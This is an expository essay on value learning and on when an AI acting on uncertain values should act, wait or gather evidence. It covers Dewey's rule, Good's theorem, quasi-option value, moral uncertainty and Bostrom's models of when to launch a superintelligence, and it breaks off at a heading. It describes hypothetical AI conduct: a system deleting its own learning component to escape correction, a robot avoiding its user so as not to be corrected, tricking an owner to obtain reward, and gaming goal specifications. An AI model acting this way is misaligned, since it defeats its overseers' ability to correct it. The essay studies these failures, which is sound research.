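# Acting on Provisional Values Before a Superintelligence Has Finished Learning What People Value

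## The problem of acting before values are known

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which a machine infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices, statements and corrections, and acts on what it infers. Writers on AI safety developed the idea mainly with superintelligence in mind, a hypothetical machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a machine would have to start acting long before its evidence was complete. Until then it would act on provisional values, the probabilities it gives to different accounts of what it should value, and some effects of its actions might be permanent.

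### Why learn values at all

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, Nate Soares explained why he thought the simplest plan, writing the right goal into the machine, was close to hopeless. If programmers tell a superintelligence to find a process that clears cancerous cells from the body without harming the patient, that goal leaves it free to steal resources or kidnap test subjects. The machine may well understand that nobody wanted this, but Soares argued that understanding gives it no motive to comply. Similarly, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

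Adding prohibitions does not help much. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building a powerful one to produce as much happiness as possible. Soares objected that the easiest way to do this is to mass-produce animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. (Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.) If the programmers insist on real humans, the machine drugs them; if they ban drugs, it stimulates the brain's pleasure centres directly. In each case the machine is maximising a count, and its goal contains no information about anything the count leaves out.

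Soares offered one experiment in support. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the resulting circuit used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This harmless result from a small program can't show how a superintelligence would behave, but it does show that a search can find solutions along a dimension its designers never considered.

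Nobody can write down a rule for spotting cats in video, so programmers train recognisers on examples. Soares considered the same approach for human values, which nobody can write down as a rule either. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the machine would generalise from the labels. It may generalise wrongly, as in an old parable he retold about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woodland. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Similarly, someone assembling examples of human happiness could forget to include animatronic dolls labelled "worthless".

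A safe learner would have to notice what its examples leave unclear and ask about it. Choosing which questions to ask is also hard. Soares imagined a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy people need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest.

### Why learning and acting overlap

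How much it matters that an AI has not finished learning what people value depends on what it may do without permission. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several types of AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be broad and long-range, without needing an order for each task. A sovereign need not be powerful (an AI that did an office job by itself would count), but the hard case is one with a lot of authority. Bostrom also thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns, and a genie told to "end poverty" would be close to a sovereign.

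A genie's pauses give people regular chances to correct its picture of their values. A sovereign pauses only if its designers make it, and the reading group's notes discuss how much that would slow it down. A daily check-in would barely slow a machine that does an enormous amount of work between check-ins. But the machine could become very slow if a person had to understand and approve every decision about its internal resources.

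Bostrom also considered a preview, in which the AI describes its actions before taking them. But a preview of a large plan has to be a summary, and the AI chooses what goes into it. The preview helps when the AI already suspects that some feature of the plan might upset people. If the AI is wrong about their values and doesn't know where, it has no reason to mention the feature they most needed to hear about.

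Designers could in principle finish the learning before they gave the machine any power. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, examined something like this in *What is ambitious value learning?* Ambitious value learning means using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function (a rule that scores whole outcomes), which an AI could then maximise to do better by people than they could do themselves. Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and record what they do. He warned that these assumptions hide problems likely to arise in practice. The first on his list was using the utility function to choose actions before it has converged, meaning before it is settled enough that more evidence would hardly change it. He gave this problem one line, without an argument, but Soares's examples suggest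 a reason for concern. An early estimate is based on data about some of what people care about and none about the rest, and a strong optimiser will push hardest where the data are missing.

In the comments under Shah's post, one reader suggested that the AI learn in two stages. It would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, perhaps in a safe and supportive setting. It would then learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this plan assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most assumptions about human error, though not correct. An AI that provided the safe setting would also already be acting on a partial account of human values, before it had finished learning them.

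In machine learning, a reward function is a rule that scores each situation or step, and a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmers supply the reward function and the agent searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

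*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) contrasts two ways of using an inferred reward function. A machine that makes decisions in a person's place needs to learn the reward function first. An assistant that works alongside the person learns while helping, so it can reduce the uncertainty that affects its current decisions. This is an advantage of learning and acting at the same time. The machine that asked about wind patterns had no decision to make, so it had no way to tell which questions mattered.

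### Dewey's rule

The formal version of a value-learning agent dates from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to the LessWrong entry *value learning*, Dewey first argued against simple reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises a reward signal will pursue the signal even where it diverges from what people care about. *Superintelligence 21*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner may come to pursue the word itself, and would gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it cares about, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

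Dewey gave the agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each that moves with the evidence. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a)\,\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, from its origin through one possible future, and $U(h)$ is the score that one candidate utility function gives to that history. The inner sum averages the scores of all the candidates, with more weight on those the evidence in that future would favour. The outer sum averages over futures, weighted by how likely each is if the agent takes action $a$. The agent takes the action that scores best on average across the accounts of value it still considers possible.

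The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. For example, an agent with authority over a river valley might give 80% to the hypothesis that the residents mainly want a reservoir and 20% to the hypothesis that they treasure the valley as it is. It then receives a petition against the reservoir, which it judges four times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The odds move from 80:20 to 80:80, so the posterior is 50% for each.

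The weights in the formula, $P(U \mid h)$, are the probabilities the agent will have after the future evidence, not the ones it has today. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post on Dewey's agent, explains this with a drone that is delivering a sandwich and doesn't know whether its owner is at home or at work. Suppose each is equally likely, the right place scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and finding out lowers the score by 0.1. If the drone judged every future by today's probabilities, it would give either destination 0.5 whatever it had found out, so finding out would only lower its score. Under Dewey's rule, the drone expects to put all the weight on the correct function once it knows where its owner is. Finding out first is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a guess.

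Soares described a dangerous version of the same mistake. His system currently gives high ratings to a world full of happy-looking dolls. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings, that it would then build fewer dolls, and that it could prevent this by deleting the part of itself that learns. If it simply takes the highest-rated action by today's ratings, it may well delete that part. Programmers could try to protect the code, but Soares thought such protection hard to trust once the system could model and modify itself. An agent that follows Dewey's rule lacks this particular motive, because it scores the future by what the evidence will support. (It may still gain by steering which evidence arrives, which is a different fault.)

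In 2014 Bostrom adopted Dewey's rule, assigning probabilities to possible worlds and, for each world, to the values that might be correct in it. Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) gives the example of an agent that assigns 3% to one utility function, 17% to another and the rest to others, and uses the weighted sum as its working utility function for the time being. The agent's goal stays fixed while these probabilities change. In Bostrom's example, the goal is to realise whatever values someone has written down in a sealed envelope, and learning changes only the agent's beliefs about the contents. Petersen adds that such an agent would have little incentive to harm people while it learns, since it would think it fairly probable that harming them goes against the instructions inside. This protection depends on the agent's prior, and an agent that started out nearly certain that the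 instructions allowed harm would not hold back.

The rule is less cautious than it may look, because it gives no special weight to irreversible actions, which permanently rule out some earlier possibilities. Flooding the valley is one such action. Before the petition, the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the residents want the reservoir and a 20% chance that they treasure the valley. Suppose flooding scores 10 in the first case and −50 in the second, while leaving the valley alone scores 0. The average for flooding is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the agent leaves the valley alone. If the −50 were −30, the average would be +2, and an agent that expected to learn nothing more would flood the valley. Permanence affects the decision only through the scores and through the agent's forecast of what it would learn by waiting. That forecast determines the value of information, which is how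 much better the agent expects to choose after learning something than before.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, one reader objected to averaging altogether. He argued that when children watch an adult, they settle on the most likely goal, whereas an agent that averages will do a bit for each of several goals and seldom be useful. The objection seems fair for fetching and carrying. In the valley, though, an agent that settled on its most likely hypothesis would build the dam at −50, −30 and −5,000 alike.

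The averages also need a common scale, which utility functions lack. If the programmers multiply one candidate's scores by ten, its ranking of outcomes stays the same but its influence on the average grows tenfold. Soares mentioned early work by Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon on toy models of agents in this position, and remarked that the problem closely resembles combining votes.

It is also unclear where the pool of utility functions and their probabilities would come from. Bostrom called the rule "wildly computationally intractable", and Petersen notes that it leaves much of the problem to the value criterion, the standard that determines which utility function is correct and that somebody still has to specify. Another reader of the Bostrom notes doubted that anyone could be sure the pool contained an adequate function. Even if it does, several functions may fit all the available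 evidence equally well, a condition called partial identifiability, and then the agent's probabilities never settle on one.

### Four ways to respond

Much of the later technical work studies the problem as an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows. The off-switch game, in which a machine decides whether to let a person turn it off, is a smaller related model. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a setting in which a robot tries to optimise a human reward it does not initially know. The machine in an assistance game therefore acts while it is still learning the objective. For one such game, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves, roughly, that the best strategy balances the return the agent can expect before it learns the true reward function against the return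 it can expect afterwards.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes the same tension with one more element. The agent has to gain reward now, learn more about the true reward, and preserve its ability to pursue whichever reward function proves correct. The paper aims for an agent that starts ambitious plans but pauses before the particular action that would destroy options, so that it can get more information first. A general penalty on impact, by contrast, would count against the whole plan from the start.

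An agent with unfinished values thus has roughly four options at any moment. The agent in the valley can act on its current average and flood the land, if that scores highest. It can wait for more evidence while the residents go without the water. It can ask the residents, which takes their time and, as Soares observed of such queries, affects the people who answer. Or it can take a step it can undo, such as building a low barrier that stores some water for a season and that a crew can remove the following year.

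## When waiting to learn is worth more than acting

Whether the agent in the valley should wait depends on how much it expects to learn and how much it would lose by delaying. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers expected utility, the average of an agent's possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If an agent loses nothing by learning something before it chooses, it expects to do at least as well as it would by choosing straight away, and better if there is any chance that the information will change its choice. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this result in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

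### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent must pick one act $a$ from a list and can first run an experiment with possible results $e$. Write $EU(a \mid e)$ for the expected utility of $a$ once the agent has seen result $e$. Then

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e) \qquad V_{\text{wait}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)$$

An agent that waits can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Let $a^*$ be the act it would pick now. Since $a^*$ is still available after any result, the best act given that result scores at least as well as $a^*$. Averaging over results gives $V_{\text{wait}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$, with equality only when one act is best for every result.

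Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare learning before acting to setting taxes state by state. A government that wants the highest total income could impose one tax regime on all fifty American states, or give each state the regime that yields the most income there. The tailored scheme does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total.

The proof is short because its conditions assume a lot. "Free" means that getting the information uses no resources, including time, and loses no opportunities. Looking must also leave the world as it was. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to check. Information can also spoil an act without physically changing anything. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography should refuse to hear who the villain is. The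 condition that looking changes nothing matters for an AI that asks people what they value, because asking can change the answer.

The agent must also trust its later self. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert into his brain a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He is better off without the experiment. Skyrms then weakens the theorem's assumptions and finds it is enough that the agent regards the coming change of mind as learning, meaning that if it supposes its later probability for some claim will be 70%, its present probability on that supposition is also 70%. The change may come from an experiment or just from thinking.

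Two further exceptions are more contentious. One comes from evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Skyrms points out that an evidential theorist would refuse a free look inside the opaque box before choosing. After looking, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, so deciding to look would be bad news about the contents.

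Ahmed and Salow describe the other exception. A clock has sixty unmarked positions, and an observer can tell where its hand points only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Her evidence therefore favours "even" whenever the true position is odd, and "odd" whenever it is even. If she is offered bets on "odd" and "even" that cost 60 cents and return a dollar if they win, she will buy neither before looking, but after looking she will always buy the losing one. The example assumes that she can't tell exactly what her own evidence is, which some philosophers deny. Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude about looking before acting shouldn't depend on how that dispute is settled.

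### A wetland and a solar farm

Suppose an AI steward has authority over a wetland and could turn it into a solar farm, but nobody could restore the wetland afterwards. The steward assigns a 60% probability to hypothesis A, that the people it serves mainly want cheap clean power, and 40% to hypothesis B, that they treasure the wetland. Building the solar farm is worth +100 under A and −120 under B. Leaving the wetland alone is worth 0 under both.

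Building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, which beats 0, so a steward that had to decide today would build. Suppose that by waiting a year it could learn for certain which hypothesis is true. It would then build under A and refrain under B, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Learning the answer is therefore worth 60 − 12 = 48, which equals the expected loss it avoids under B (0.4 × 120). The steward should wait if the expected loss from the delay is less than 48.

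Certain knowledge is rare, so suppose the steward commissions a survey that is right 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. The survey points to A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it does, the steward's probability for A rises to 0.48/0.56, about 86%, and building is worth about 68.6. If it points to B, the probability of A drops to about 27% and building is worth −60, so the steward leaves the wetland alone. Waiting for the survey is therefore worth 0.56 × 68.6, or 38.4, which is 26.4 more than building now.

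Following the advice of a survey with accuracy $q$ is worth $60q - 48(1-q) = 108q - 48$. This exceeds 12 only if $q$ is above 60/108, about 55.6%.

| Accuracy of the survey | Value of waiting for it, before delay costs | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0 |
| 55.6% | 12 | 0 |
| 60% | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| 90% | 49.2 | 37.2 |
| 100% | 60 | 48 |

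A survey with an accuracy between 50% and 55.6% shifts the steward's probabilities a little, but not enough to change its decision. The steward builds whenever it gives A a probability above 120/220, about 54.5%, and A would stay above that threshold even if the survey pointed to B. Since the steward would build whatever the survey found, the survey is worth nothing to it. (A survey that was wrong more than 55.6% of the time would be useful, since the steward could reverse its findings.) Evidence that fits A and B equally well is also worth nothing, however much of it there is.

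The value of waiting depends heavily on how close the steward is to changing its mind. If it gave A a 95% probability, building now would be worth 89 and certain knowledge 95, so it should give up at most 6 to wait. But that steward may be overconfident, and it can't detect this from its own calculation. An agent with badly calibrated provisional values will misjudge both what to do and how much it would gain by checking.

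### Choices that cannot be undone

The wetland can't be restored, but Good's theorem doesn't take that into account. It compares choosing before seeing the evidence with choosing after, and assumes that an agent can't revise an early choice. Economists took up the question of permanence in the 1970s, while studying whether to develop wild land. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Henry, both from 1974. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) states the result, which is that uncertainty about future benefits favours postponing an all-or-nothing investment that can't be undone if the decision-maker may learn more, even when waiting has a cost.

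The extra value of waiting became known as quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and stresses that it requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. In the wetland example, a steward that waited a year and learned the truth would get 60, but if it learned nothing, it would build anyway and get its 12 a year late. The quasi-option value is the difference, 48.

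Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that this differs from the value of information. Suppose the year's delay reduces the payoff by 20. Learning still adds 48 to the value of waiting, but it adds only 28 to the value of the decision as a whole. A steward with no prospect of learning would act at once and get 12, while one who waits to learn gets 60 − 20 = 40.

The case for waiting is weaker if the steward can remove the panels and restore the wetland. Suppose doing so brings a total loss of 10, including the harm in the meantime. The steward can then build today, learn the truth while the farm is running, and remove the farm if B is true. Building today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. Waiting is worth 60 minus the loss from delay, so it is better only if that loss is less than 4.

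The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can only find out how they feel about a solar farm by living near one, a steward that waits learns nothing. It might instead build on a twentieth of the site. If harm and benefit scale with area, and the trial settles the question, this is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 6 = 57.6 before subtracting any loss from delay, which is nearly as much as learning the answer with certainty and without doing any harm. But the trial permanently destroys a small part of the wetland, and the wetland may not lose value in proportion to the area destroyed.

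### Better information does not always favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared a decision-maker who will learn a lot before a second decision with one who will learn little. In an all-or-nothing choice, better information later can raise but not lower the value of holding back. The value of committing now doesn't depend on later information, because committing leaves nothing for that information to influence. So if holding back is best when the later information is poor, it is still best when the information is good.

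Many choices are a matter of degree, and these are harder. Epstein's test depends on how the extra value from a slightly larger first choice changes with the probabilities that the decision-maker holds after the news. In his notation, $J(x, \xi)$ is the best expected utility available after first choice $x$ when those later probabilities are $\xi$, so the extra value is the slope $\partial J/\partial x$. If this slope is a convex function of $\xi$, better information raises the best first choice. If it is concave, better information lowers it, and if it is neither, the effect can go either way. Irreversibility is not part of the condition itself.

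In one of his models, a planner decides how much farmland to keep and how much to pave for highways, and can later pave more but never less. An extra acre of farmland is worth nothing if the planner later learns something that makes it want more highway, and worth something if it learns something that makes it want farms. The value of an extra acre is therefore a convex function of the planner's beliefs, so better information favours keeping more land, as one would expect. But his models of a consumer's savings and a firm's investment gave no general answer. Spending wealth is irreversible in the sense that it limits what a consumer can do later, yet the prospect of learning sooner may lead the consumer to spend more now.

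For example, a household might have 100 sacks of grain to divide between eating this year and sowing for the next, and want to eat the same amount in both years. One of its two fields will return two sacks for each one sown, and the other will return nothing. If the household can't find out which field is fertile, it sows half its seed in each and gets back what it sowed, so it eats 50 sacks and sows 50. If it will find out before sowing, it can put all its seed in the fertile field and double it, so it can eat about 67 sacks now and sow about 33. It needs to save less because the information makes each sown sack return more.

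Narain and colleagues thought that economists had read too much into such cases. They argued that the conditions in later papers were sufficient but not necessary for better information to favour flexibility, so the effect could hold even where the conditions failed. They also questioned what counts as flexible. A firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards, might seem to keep its options open by buying few machines. Narain and colleagues defined the flexible choice as the one that leaves the most room for later decisions, and concluded that the effect holds for this apparent counterexample. They considered the two remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* adds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between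 periods, as in the example of the household with the grain.

For the AI steward, the simple result covers the decision whether to build at all. If the steward is choosing how much of the wetland to build on, it can't assume that the prospect of a better survey is a reason to build less. It has to calculate which choice leaves more options open later.

### When the uncertainty is about values

Good's proof concerns uncertain facts, whereas hypotheses A and B are accounts of what people value. The proof still applies if the agent treats what people value as another unknown fact and keeps a fixed goal of serving it. Good's theorem assumes that the agent has the same goal when it decides whether to gather evidence and when it acts on that evidence. Soares's system, which would delete the part of itself that learns, violates this assumption because it judges the future by current ratings. Arbital,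 an online collection of explanations that covers AI alignment, describes a milder case, in which a delivery robot goes out of its way to avoid its user in case he corrects it.

Dewey's rule fixes this problem, and according to Arbital, an agent following it values information about values exactly as it values any other information. Another fix is to let the robot learn that its user would object to being avoided. This is easier to build, but the robot then learns something more like a set of instructions than an account of what the user values.

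*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) treats a version of this problem in economics. It derives option values for biodiversity and unique places from uncertainty about future preferences, and finds strong reasons to conserve them. Preferences that may change differ somewhat from preferences that are settled but unknown. Waiting for preferences to change is a way of learning only if the later preferences have some authority over the present choice.

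The problem is deeper when someone knows all the relevant facts and still doesn't know what is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years, but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In the book's account, someone like Alice has a credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Each theory rates the options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. The book's default rule, where the theories allow it, is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

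The last chapter before the conclusion covers moral information, and the default rule gives a way to calculate its value. Suppose Alice is 30% confident in a theory on which donating is better than the meal by 50, and 70% confident in one on which it is worse by 10. On the default rule she donates, for an expected 15 − 7 = 8. If she could find out which theory was correct, she would donate only if it was the first, for an expected 15, so the answer is worth 7 to her. The wetland calculation works the same way. But MacAskill and colleagues don't expect anyone to resolve the hard moral questions soon, and people still have to act. An hour of moral philosophy is therefore more like a survey of unknown accuracy than like certain knowledge, and no later event is likely to show whether its conclusion was right.

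The calculation also requires moral theories that measure how much better one option is than another. The book distinguishes these from theories that only rank options, which it treats by analogy with voting. If hypothesis B only ranked the wetland above the solar farm, the −120 and the 48 would have no meaning. Even when both hypotheses give amounts, the steward needs a common scale for them, as Dewey's rule does. If B's units were worth half as much, building now would score 36 and certain knowledge would add only 24. If they were worth twice as much, the steward would already leave the wetland alone, and certain knowledge would add 60.

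### Refining values by reflection

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for an agent that gets clearer about its own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. They seem to be competing for a fixed prize until they reflect and realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

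In their model, an agent refines its values by splitting an act it has considered only roughly, such as "divide the orange", into more specific versions, and asking how much it values each. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the values it will give to the two versions, and $p$ the share of the original act that it will assign to the first. If the original act was the agent's best, with value $V_0$, then

$$V_0 = \mathbb{E}[\,p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_2\,] < \mathbb{E}[\max(u_1, u_2)]$$

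The equality holds because the agent's present valuation already equals what it expects its valuation to be after thinking. The inequality holds because the larger of two different numbers exceeds a weighted average of them. Without reflecting, the agent would get some mixture of the two versions, but after reflecting it can choose the better one. Suppose the steward values "build the solar farm" at 12 without having compared the north bank with the south. If it expects to value one bank at 22 and the other at 2 after reflection, and can't yet say which, reflection is worth 10.

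Good's theorem shows only that information does no harm, but London and Mohseni derive a strictly positive gain. They assume that the agent is truly uncertain, with a continuous spread of possible outcomes, so that the two versions never tie. This rules out cases like the steward's 52% survey, which was worthless because it could not change the choice. They also assume that reflection is free and that deciding to reflect isn't evidence about anything.

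The assumption about present and expected valuations, called the Refinement Reflection Principle, is the same kind of trust in one's later self that Skyrms found underlying Good's theorem. An agent that foresaw its values drifting in a particular direction, under pressure or manipulation, would not satisfy it. The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's own later valuations. An AI acting on provisional human values could improve its plans according to hypotheses that all miss something people care about, and this would still qualify as a gain under the theorem, so more thought about what the AI already believes can't replace evidence from people.

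Reflection may sometimes remove the need to weigh values against each other. London and Mohseni consider an agent whose options pull two values in opposite directions. They prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing a version of an act that does at least as well as every alternative on both values, and better on at least one, if the agent's uncertainty allows for such a version. The steward, for example, might find a layout over an old car park beside the wetland that is worth 100 under A and 0 under B. It could then build without knowing which hypothesis was true or how the units of the two hypotheses compare. The theorem doesn't give the size of the probability of finding such an option, and it may be tiny.

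When each round of reflection has a fixed cost, London and Mohseni advise continuing as long as the next refinement is expected to gain at least what it costs. This assumes that each refinement gains less than the one before, which they offer as a plausible empirical pattern, but learning doesn't always follow it. Suppose the steward must decide in advance how many independent surveys to commission, each with an accuracy of 80%. The first adds 26.4, as before. The second adds only 1.9, because when the two surveys disagree the steward is back at its original 60% and builds. The third adds 8.4, because two surveys favoring B can now outweigh one favoring A. At a price of 3 per survey, a steward that stopped as soon as the next survey added less than it cost would buy one and expect 35.4 after costs. Buying three would raise that to 39.8.

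## What waiting costs

In the wetland example, the steward should wait for certain knowledge if the delay costs less than 48. For an AI that could cure most diseases or end humanity by mistake, writers disagree widely about how much a delay costs, mainly because they disagree about whose lives count. Some would accept a delay of ten million years for a slightly safer outcome, while others think a few months can be too long.

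### Why delay may be cheap

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to make any delay disastrous. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If an advanced civilization could draw $10^{42}$ computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$ operations per second, it could sustain $10^{38}$ human lives at once. Delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would lose about that many possible lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ per second. If the settlers were biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives per second.

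Bostrom concluded that even someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically change the timing of space settlement only by years or decades. If the stars offer a billion good years, raising the probability of getting them by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom put the figure at over ten million. He counted as existential risks both extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. An AI that remade the world on a mistaken account of what people value could do that, so the calculation also favours letting it learn for a long time first.

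This conclusion rests on the ethical assumptions that creating a life that would otherwise never exist is a gain, and that such a life counts as much as any other, however many people there are and however far in the future it comes. Bostrom thought his view of the waste could hold under some discounting of the future. But a constant yearly discount rate greatly changes the trade-off between delay and safety. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% multiplies the expected value by 1.02, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, a two-year delay cancels that gain.

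### Why delay may be expensive

In the same paper, Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, on which morality concerns people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody suffers a loss by never being born. On this view, extinction is bad because it would shorten the lives of people now alive by perhaps 40 years each. Delay is also bad because some of these people might otherwise have lived to benefit from advanced technology.

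Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day. In his first model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability $x$, launching raises life expectancy when $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, or when $x$ is below about 97%. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

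The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and declines at a continuous rate $r$. The launch time that gives the longest expected life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or immediately, if this is negative. Some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports are:

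| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

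A long delay is best only when the starting risk is high and research makes slow progress. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens some of the best delays. For instance, if the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29.1 years.

The model overstates what waiting costs at first. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, since a constant rate of 1 in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of roughly eight billion people. Most of those alive now are far from the age at which they will probably die. Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a delay of almost eleven years, compared with eight months in the table, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 6.4%. (The delay would be a little shorter if the model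 let the death rate rise as today's population ages.)

Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would replace the death rate in the formula with the yearly chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1%, the best delay in the same case is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is 0.9%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier model that also weighs AI risk against background risk, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

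Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drew strong objections. *Full speed ahead*, by Häggström, calls its position accelerationist and abhorrent. In the LessWrong comments, one reader said that the surgery analogy ignores what the patient wants: people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A second reader thought that the person-affecting assumption settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse that view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible one. The gap between eight months and 29 years suggests that the second reader was right about how much the assumption matters. A third reader pointed out that the comparison leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under people who control the AI.

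The paper's more detailed models favour a short pause after a capable system exists but before it is widely deployed, so that researchers can study the system itself. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, research on the finished system reduces its risk by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the system starts at 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. It would be 6.3 years if medicine had already cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch. This suggests that an AI steward could reduce the harm from waiting while it learns what people value by providing cures first and postponing irreversible actions.

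Bostrom also added safety tests, which riskier systems fail more often. The tests raised expected utility in all eight of his scenarios, as one would expect from Good's theorem. They delayed launch in some scenarios and brought it forward in others.

### The long reflection

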